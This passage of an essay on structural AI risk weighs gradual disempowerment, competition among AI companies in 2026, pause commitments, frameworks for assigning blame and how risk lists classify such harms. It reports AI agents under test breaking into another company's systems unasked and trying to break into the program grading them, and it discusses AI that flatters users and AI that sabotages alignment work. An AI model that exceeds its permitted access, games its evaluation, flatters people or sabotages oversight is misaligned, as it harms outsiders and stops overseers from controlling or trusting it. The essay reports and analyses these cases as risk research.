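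On culture, the critic expects people who own the wealth to keep deciding what sells. People harmed by manipulative products will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. The tobacco industry's long success suggests that such copying can be slow, and the critic doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Like Shulman, the critic expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders before they lose control of the state. Only a few dozen people, including Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies, would need to cooperate. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating.

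After a couple of days' work, the critic guesses that a world in which researchers solve technical alignment but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This estimate doesn't cover a world in which most people gradually lose influence while a small elite keeps it, which the critic finds much more convincing.

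### How much the reduction explains

Someone outside that elite may not see much difference. If a few dozen people control everything and eight billion control nothing, it is unclear whether humanity has lost its influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not specify how influence is spread among people, so one can read its definition either way. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether "human disempowerment" means that everyone loses power or almost everyone does.

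Power can also become concentrated without a power grab. A coup is a case of misuse, because someone uses AI to take control illegally. The critic acknowledges that an elite could instead end up with all the power by letting markets run while everyone else became unnecessary. Nobody would have to break a law, and safeguards against coups wouldn't help.

The half of the argument that appeals to misalignment has a similar difficulty. The critic also tries to build the most convincing version of the paper's story and finds it stronger than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers. Buyers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. They adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, for example that an AI's own projects are as good a use of resources as any. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority.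 The AI in this story is misaligned because of demand and competition. Companies could have made it truthful but didn't, because truthful AI sold badly.

The critic doubts that such mild misalignment would last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would probably either make progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. If they sabotaged it, the danger would be power-seeking AI, which is already the standard AI risk.

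They also disagree about when to act. The critic would leave most of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may not. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could weaken the usual means of correction before people recognise the harm. Much depends on which warning comes first. Mass unemployment would be obvious, but by then strikes would have lost their force. Elections might still work if governments continued to respect them.

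### AI as an amplifier

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) regard AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they reject the idea that it will run society. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

The large systemic harms they list include job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power. People and organisations cause these harms by using AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies society's existing instabilities. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and then political movements that fought them. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

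This view rests on their rejection of *technological determinism*, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* emphasises that many steps lie between a new capability and its effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when organisations use AI, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to influence them. Organisations don't always adopt better technology, either. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

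Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of determinism. He argues that their story contains only feedback that makes matters worse and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, countries that adopt it at different speeds, and possibly major social conflict before the most advanced systems arrive. These reactions could stop or reverse the process, but they could also be dangerous themselves. His criticism is therefore a reason to think the predicted path less likely, but it does not show that the future is safe.

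The charge is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, and their argument relies more on competition than on any inner logic of technology. They cite Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk, on how economic and military competition can constrain large-scale outcomes even though each participant is free to ignore it for a while. To answer this argument, a critic has to show that the competition is weak or that rules could restrain it, not just that people make choices.

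The pace of change does not settle the matter either. *ai is not normal technology* objects that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues assume gradual change, so slow adoption of AI by companies is weaker evidence against their view than against predictions of a sudden takeover. Their deeper disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over what people will do once AI is everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If so, institutions will still need people, and people will keep the influence this gives them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep such supervisors to lose to competitors that don't.

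### How smaller harms might add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers a way to connect systemic harms with existential risk. Researchers had usually pictured an existential catastrophe as *decisive*, caused by one abrupt event such as an AI takeover. She adds an *accumulative* path, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

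For example, false AI-generated news might reduce trust in public institutions, while automation puts many people out of work and surveillance turns them against the government. An attack on the electricity supply that a healthier society would have survived could then cause this one to collapse. In the terms used for the Haitian earthquake, AI would have increased the vulnerability, but the hazard might have nothing to do with AI.

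Kasirzadeh's path ends in a breakdown, whereas gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, may leave institutions running efficiently without serving people. Both accounts explain how harms that each look tolerable could together become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kasirzadeh's distinction roughly matches their own shift of attention, but they think her account relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers. Their own concern is the present course of capitalism. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much disruption a society could absorb, so she shows that ordinary harms could have an existential result, but not that this is likely.

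### Whether the problem is only capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He said that most fears about AI, and about technology in general, are best understood as fears about capitalism. He asked listeners to imagine a world run on the principles of a country like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. People there, he suggested, would worry much less about new technology. He argued that companies lay people off to reduce their costs, and that putting people out of work is not an inherent purpose of machines.

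He claimed only that people in such a world could judge a technology on its merits, not that every technology would become harmless. The argument works well for much of today's automation. When a company replaces its call-centre staff with software, how badly the workers suffer depends largely on what income they have left and whether they find other work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks that machines could not do, such as deciding what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may also take the tasks to which people would have moved. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse as the last human tasks disappear. Rising wages in the early years would therefore not disprove their theory.

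A nineteenth-century factory owner also wanted to spend as little as possible on workers, but could not do without them. Workers used their power to withhold labour to win higher wages and shorter hours. AI that could do every job would take that power away without changing the owner's motives.

Some of the pressure would also remain without capitalism. A state with no private companies would still compete with other states. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI administrators could work faster than human ones and, if the state controlled them successfully, would not take bribes or build up power of their own. Those advantages would appeal to governments under any economic system. People may also choose an AI companion because it is more patient than their friends. Ending capitalism would still remove one important source of pressure and probably slow the process.

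It is harder to say whether better institutions alone would be enough. Denmark pays for its welfare state largely by taxing people's income and spending. If wages disappeared, the government would have to tax AI profits, which might bring in far more money. Danes could be richer than ever, but they would rely on leaders who no longer needed their work, their taxes or their military service.

Norway offers some reassurance that a government with an independent income need not turn against its citizens. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, and it has remained a democracy and saved much of the money in a public fund. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and Norwegians still staff the government, pay taxes and serve in the army. The example shows that good institutions can survive when a state needs its people somewhat less, but not what would happen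 if the state hardly needed them at all.

Chiang's thought experiment also applies to the entire world at once, which removes the problem that a country protecting its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. In reality, countries would have to solve that problem before they could all resemble Denmark.

Capitalism is therefore only one cause of gradual disempowerment. It can produce poverty and inequality on its own, but companies still need workers and customers unless AI can replace people. If AI can replace them, good institutions could probably prevent poverty, but it is uncertain whether they could preserve people's influence.

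### If every institution acts rationally

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, objects to the label "governance failure" because he sees gradual disempowerment as a rational equilibrium, in which each institution responds sensibly to its circumstances. In his account, governments reward attention to visible crises, so careful human deliberation begins to look like a wasteful delay. Officials hand more decisions to AI and lose the expertise to make them. Rebuilding that expertise later would take more resources than any institution could justify while it faced urgent problems.

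His paper is more useful for this argument than as evidence. In his simulation, standard safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures follow from his assumptions and are not forecasts.

The conclusion also goes too far, because rational behaviour by each institution does not rule out a governance failure. In a game-theoretic equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing course alone, but all of them may still be worse off than they would be under a rule that bound everyone, as Critch's boards were. Sahoo himself proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of bodies that prevent disasters, and he would reserve some decisions for human deliberation.

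### The four tests and the rival remedies

The proximate-cause test is of little help here. In the absolute version, the last link might be an AI-run company that buys up farmland. In the relative version, the harm is a lasting condition, and there may be no final event. Capable AI, competition and the absence of binding rules are all causes under the but-for test, but almost no individual company or ministry is. The norm test also identifies few causes, because people usually praise managers and officials for saving money.

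The result of the remedy test depends on which classification one accepts.

| Classification | What to change | Proposed remedies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct AI risk (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions' shrinking need for people | Mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, AI delegates that represent people, research on aligning whole institutions | Companies and states gain by evading the limits |
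| Misalignment (*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*) | AI that does not serve its users | Truthful AI advisers, and AI that represents each citizen's political interests | Customers may prefer flattery |
| Concentration of power (the same notes) | Control by a small elite | Urgent work against coups, with a response to slower changes as they appear | The elite may block later reforms |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | How organisations use AI | Policy aimed at deployment, and greater resilience | Governments must adapt quickly to harms that nobody predicted |
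| Capitalism (Chiang) | Companies' power over people's livelihoods | A strong safety net, perhaps with a basic income | Citizens come to depend on the state |
| Rational equilibrium (Sahoo) | Incentives inside institutions | Protected budgets and deliberately slow decisions | Slower states may lose to faster ones |

Several of these remedies are compatible. Taxes on AI profits could pay for Chiang's safety net, and truthful advisers would help under any of the classifications. The remedies conflict most over human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues would require it for critical decisions, although they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The critic thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep control from a well-aligned and more competent AI, and compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old. The choice between these positions depends on how confidently anyone could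 verify that the AI was well aligned.

Better measurement would help settle which classification fits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. If AI spread widely and people still earned most of their income from work, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look stronger. If income moved to a small number of owners who remained in charge, the evidence would favour concentration of power. If AI systems directed a growing volume of spending that benefited no identifiable person, the evidence would support Kulveit and colleagues. A single government could start collecting these figures without slowing its companies down or waiting for other countries to agree.

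## Competition among AI companies in 2026: whether blaming the structure excuses the participants

Critch and Kulveit's group, as outside observers, attributed a possible disaster to competition. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to explain their own conduct the same way. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it could not promise to hold back dangerous models on its own. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down together. It seems unfair to blame a company for what follows if competition really leaves it no room to slow down. But competition consists of what the companies do, and critics suspect that "the structure" is a convenient excuse.

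### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that the company would pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

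Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced that commitment with a list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and a list of more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic cited a "collective action problem", in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but nobody wants to go first. It argued that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was making a forecast rather than claiming that competition had already forced it to cut corners.

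An appendix lists the circumstances in which Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The first three rows below summarise the appendix, and the fourth follows from what the appendix omits.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
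| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The collective action argument describes the last situation, which is also where a pause would hurt a company most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

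Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It also blamed slow governments and "an anti-regulatory political climate", and it expected that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND judged that its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Competition explains only part of this, because a company with no rivals would still have had ambiguous tests and a security standard it could not reach. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone, at reasonable cost.

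*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, called the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant so far. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about how much the company had ever promised. One pointed out that an earlier account of such promises had expressed hope in government policy and left room for escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd to read "we will delay if needed" as containing an unspoken exception for when rivals do not delay.

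### Competitors, rivals abroad and missing rules

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the agents also tried to break into the program grading them.

Amodei cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators with nearly the access of employees, that companies in democratic countries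 agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead the rival laboratories xAI and Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was more reserved. He said that alignment could become what limits how fast his company scales up its models, as The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports.

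Amodei's case for acting together relies partly on competition among companies. He wrote that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom", and Karpf, otherwise one of his sharper critics, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). David Sacks, who chairs a council that advises the US president on science and technology, did not accept that competition prevented anyone from slowing down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", arguing that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and so didn't need anyone's permission. He also thought they had selfish reasons to slow down, because customers dislike unpredictable models and courts could make the companies pay for a damaging cyberattack.

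Sacks has a point about market position, but two market leaders can still fear each other. He proposed that they agree not to build superintelligence and told them to stop pretending they needed an exemption from competition law, though that law may restrict agreements between rivals to limit what they develop. Altman partly agreed, writing on 13 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting on the work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that missing rules leave a company little room to act.

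The argument about rivals abroad mostly concerns China. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its systems safe, but an even race would leave "no options". Anthropic has also argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first protects its advantage in computing power. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Governments made matters worse. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

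In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The comparison fits the United States Congress fairly well, but companies also help decide which rules exist. Sacks suspected the two leaders of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors, and the New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Karpf had nearly the opposite complaint in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's outside evaluators would have no serious penalties behind them. Amodei had compared them to banking supervisors, but supervisors can change what a bank does because the government can impose such penalties.

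### The pauses as evidence

Before Amodei wrote, OpenAI had already paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. The pause came after its agents' alarming behavior had become public, and OpenAI then released Astra to a limited group of users.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can hold back before something goes wrong. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next major model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had switched from improving the models' abilities to working on security,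 monitoring and safeguards, and more than a hundred other employees were joining them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic therefore slowed down while a close rival was moving quickly, and its own policy probably did not require it to. Anthropic had promised to delay if it had a clear lead, but that is unlikely, since Amodei wrote that American laboratories were rarely more than a few months apart.

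A six-week delay is short compared with the year or two that Amodei thought would matter, but it is a larger share of the companies' leads. He put the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A quarter of that, the fraction he had suggested in 2025, would be between six and thirteen weeks. Six weeks would also be nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The effective delay is shorter because Anthropic continued smaller research projects that will recover some of the lost time.

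The timing also makes the sacrifice hard to judge. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. Karpf had observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale of shares. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 and that it would be "ill-advised" to do so amid such concerns about safety. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Altman's finance chief had recently told employees a sale could come as early as 2027, so he may not have given up much.

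These episodes refute the claim that a leading company cannot stop at all, but not the more careful claim in Anthropic's policy that one company's pause might do little for everyone else's safety.

### When one company's restraint makes a difference

Whether it does depends on how the companies' risks combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

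1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

If one company stops, the figure falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent, so that company cannot truthfully say that its restraint would change nothing. Its withdrawal would make the world less safe, as Anthropic feared, only if the risk from each of the other four rose by about a quarter or more, to above about 1.25 per cent.

That might happen if the others relied on the careful company's research or example. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its own, and OpenAI matched its promise on evaluators within a day. Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems faster, and that a company could set the same good example from second place. If he is right, staying in the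 race could raise the others' risk as well as lower it.

The calculation changes if the danger lies in a capability that somebody will reach anyway. The companies are then like Assassin and Backup, and one company's pause only postpones the danger, though Amodei was asking for a postponement.

The New Indian Express describes a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that makes the companies' excuse more precise. Two players each decide whether to race or pause, and their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Some values lead both to pause or both to race. In an intermediate case the researchers call Trust, both would rather pause but each fears the other will cheat. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the player behind races to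 catch up.

Even if a company in the Trust situation cannot stop alone, it has a duty to make its own restraint easy to check, which is the best argument for embedded evaluators. In Subversion, where the newspaper places Amodei's essay, reassurance from the leader is not enough. The newspaper reports that, in the model, the trailing player's greater fear of catastrophe ends the sprint, not a smaller supply of chips. It adds that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

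Participants can also change the conditions that supposedly trap them. A president who says that the winner takes everything makes the prize look larger, and so does a company that tells investors to expect a $30 trillion market, as Karpf says Anthropic did. Verification is harder to change with words, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering routine questions.

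Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, argued for relying on rules that would apply to everyone. Anthropic had imposed a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier could be used to help develop later ones, with an exception for safety work. He asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that only law could ensure that companies generally complied. A start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker objected that nobody had explained how to align the officials in charge of such a rule.

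### Explaining the Hugging Face attack

Explanations of the summer's attack differed in where they placed responsibility. Saying that autonomous agents went out of control suggests that the technology is at fault. Saying that a test was badly configured shifts the fault to whoever designed it, though the phrase can make a decision about containment sound like a clerical error. Saying that the whole industry is moving too fast makes OpenAI one example among many. It matters a great deal for assigning responsibility whether the year's hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from what Alberto called "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", though he wrote that the distinction was irrelevant for his purposes.

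Press reports added to the confusion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the agents as part of a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which makes Hugging Face sound like a partner rather than the victim. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reported more accurately that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company.

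The four tests mostly point to OpenAI and its system. The agents were the proximate cause, and OpenAI's decision to run the test without adequate containment was a but-for cause. Nobody has shown that the company would have run it differently without competitors. Both the agents and the company departed from what people expected of them. OpenAI was also best placed to prevent a repetition. The attack was therefore an accident in the sense safety researchers use, however much commercial pressure contributed.

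A future disaster caused by the race itself might be different. If one company had held back, a rival might have done the same thing anyway, and fast releases might be so common that they violated no norm. The summer's attack does not show that this has happened.

### Whether "accident" or "structural" lets people off

Krueger's post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* is partly about blame. He expects companies to release AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology that can harm outsiders. He argues that calling the result an "accident" absolves the people who built and released it, many of whom should have known better. He also rejects "misuse" because it suggests malicious intent, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are only somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit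 to themselves.

Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the words have the opposite effect. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max airliner "accidents" and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that talk of accidents would lead people to ask developers to be more careful while ignoring the incentives that make them careless.

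Homeland Security News Wire uses the same airliner to make Krueger's point. It says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations, and treats this as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competition. The two uses are compatible, because Boeing is still to blame for what it hid even though competition with Airbus explains its hurry.

Ordinary usage does not settle whether the word "accident" excuses the people involved. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, noted that an official commission on the nuclear "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter replied that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Someone proposed "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who did not feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody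 else. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, examined the harms of large language models. In March 2023, the four took a firmer position on builders when they responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. They wrote that the builders of these systems are accountable, not the artefacts. They described the race as a series of decisions that companies make for profit, not a predetermined path, and wanted regulation to shape those decisions. One can therefore ask for better rules without accepting the lack of them as an excuse for what companies do.

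### From intent to accident

A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing the law's levels of fault, which depend on what a person knew or should have known about the harm. These levels allow finer distinctions than "accident" and "misuse".

| Level | State of mind | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | An engineer directs an AI agent to sabotage a rival |
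| Oblique intent | Knows the harm is a practically certain side effect | A manager releases a tool knowing it will destroy customers' records |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a real chance and takes it without good reason | Executives ignore a warning that agents may escape a test |
| Negligence | Does not notice the risk, but should have | Nobody checks whether a test can reach the internet |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | A model fails in a way that no competent person had foreseen |

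Most of Krueger's worries belong in the middle rows, between the villain and the blameless engineer. The boundaries are less clear in court. Crump argues in the *Hofstra Law Review* that in real cases even "intent" is less definite than it seems, because juries usually have to infer it from circumstances. The finer levels matter most in criminal law. English courts, for instance, call defendants reckless only if they actually foresaw the risk. In claims for compensation, the main division is between intention and negligence, according to the Federalist Society's *Intention versus Negligence*.

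Public warnings affect a company's position on this scale. Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless", and estimated that dangerous swarms of agents might be six to twelve months away. An executive who has published such a forecast can hardly claim later that nobody could have known. Companies could therefore be tempted to investigate and publish less. The category of negligence limits this temptation, because deliberate ignorance is a poor defence when a reasonable developer would have investigated the risk.

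Recklessness and negligence both depend on whether a risk was reasonable, and an AI company might cite competition to argue that its risk was. It might say that a less careful rival would otherwise have set the pace, or that it did what everyone in the industry did. An American appeals court rejected an excuse like the second in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case does not fit AI perfectly, because a radio cost the owner little and did not help a competitor, but it fits well for precautions that take little money or effort, such as isolating a test properly.

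Sacks would rely on this kind of liability instead of requiring approval before release. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen strict product liability, under rules that apply from 9 December. Liability works best when a victim can trace a harm to a product and the company can pay. It offers little after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves no working courts.

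### Many hands in a laboratory, a legislature and a fund

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can punish a person for things they could not have known or prevented, and blaming the whole group, which leaves nobody answerable for their own part. He preferred to judge each person by whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He did not think a person escaped responsibility because somebody else would have done the same thing.

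In an AI laboratory, one team designs a test, another connects it to a network, a safety reviewer signs a form, and an executive sets the date. If agents escape, each may have made a small mistake that another person's work should have caught. The chief executive bears more responsibility than the others, though not all of it, because he or she decides how much time the reviewers have. Pressure from competitors might reduce the blame, but losing customers falls far short of compulsion, and the pauses of 2026 show that executives could delay work for weeks when they chose to.

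Legislators contribute by failing to act. A single member of Congress cannot pass a law, so it would be unfair to hold one member responsible for the whole failure, but a member can propose a bill, demand a hearing or vote against delay. Members also could not easily plead ignorance after Anthropic, OpenAI and their critics had all argued about the danger in public.

Investors differ much more in how responsible they are. A large early backer with a board seat may have pressed for a faster release, and would then share the blame for it. Somebody whose pension fund bought Anthropic's shares in November contributed almost nothing and may not know they own any. Thompson's approach gives a clear verdict on the backer but hardly any on the pension saver, even though the savings of millions of such people help fund the race.

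### Young's shared responsibility

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of cases like the pensioner's. She used the example of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and cannot find another she can afford near her work. The landlords and agents she meets follow the rules, and some are kind, but she still faces homelessness. Young called this a *structural injustice*, a harm that arises when many people pursue their own aims within accepted norms and leave others vulnerable to deprivation or domination as a result.

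In such cases, Young thought it was a mistake to look only for a culprit. Everyone whose actions help sustain the process shares a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others. This responsibility concerns future action and does not imply guilt, though anyone who did commit a wrong can still be blamed for it. How much a person ought to do depends on their power, how much they benefit from the present arrangement, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act through existing groups.

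| | AI laboratory | Legislator | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Large: it decides when to train and release | Can bind every company, but only with a majority | Small, except for large funds and board members |
| Benefit from the race | Revenue, talent and a high share price | Growth and investment at home | Returns on the shares |
| Interest in changing it | A rule binding everyone would protect a careful company from careless rivals | Protecting voters | Avoiding a disaster that hurts all their holdings |
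| Ability to act together | Shared standards, within the limits of competition law | Committees, parties and contacts abroad | Joint votes by pension funds |

On this view, a laboratory that says "the structure made us do it" is responsible for changing that structure. Anthropic's legislative proposals, its delay and its evaluators count as attempts to meet that responsibility, provided that they are more than publicity. A company that blamed the race while lobbying against every common rule would fail to meet it. The pensioner is not guilty of anything, but could reasonably ask how the fund votes its shares.

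Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that if people are responsible for the future but never guilty about the past, they can neglect their duty year after year and start each year with a clean record. She argued that a person who had a duty to act and did nothing has earned some blame by the time it is too late. Her objection matters for AI companies because there is a dated record of their warnings. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that no developer had yet had to choose between pausing alone and continuing alongside careless rivals. If a developer faces that choice in 2028, people can judge Anthropic partly by what it did in the meantime to make the choice easier, and Congress by what it did with the proposal for a waiting period.

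## How risk lists and EU law file structural risk, and who must act as a result

Under Young's account, everyone in the race has some responsibility for changing it, but no particular task. Companies, auditors and regulators often take their tasks from lists of AI risks. An auditor with a checklist examines what is on it, and a law may attach duties to only some risks, so it matters whether a list includes structural catastrophes and under what heading.

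### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, merged existing lists of AI risks into one database. They gathered 17,288 distinct records, starting with a search in April 2024, and screened 7,945 of them using software that learned from their decisions which documents to show next. They kept 43 documents and later added 31 that experts suggested. They copied 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from these 74 documents, following the original wording as closely as they could.

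These counts come from Version 4, which added nine documents and about 200 risks on 4 December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The Initiative still listed that update as its latest in August 2026.

Slattery and colleagues count any misfortune that might be "associated with" developing or deploying AI as an AI risk. "Associated with" is a much weaker link than "caused by", so even a nuclear war that involves no AI system could qualify.

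They sorted the risks in two ways, by cause and by kind of hazard or harm. The causal classification records whether humans or an AI system bring the risk about (*entity*), whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal (*intent*), and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment (*timing*). Each of these fields also has an "other" option. The second classification has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

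The team adapted both classifications from earlier ones. The domains came from a 2022 classification of risks from language models, which did not cover races between developers or failures of regulation, so the team added "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" as subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harm. The causal classification first had a field for the "cause" of a risk, but the coders found this too broad because intent and timing also seemed to be part of the cause. They replaced it with a field for the actor, later named "entity".

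The repository therefore treats governance failure as one kind of AI risk, and attributes most examples of it to people.

| Risks | Human | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
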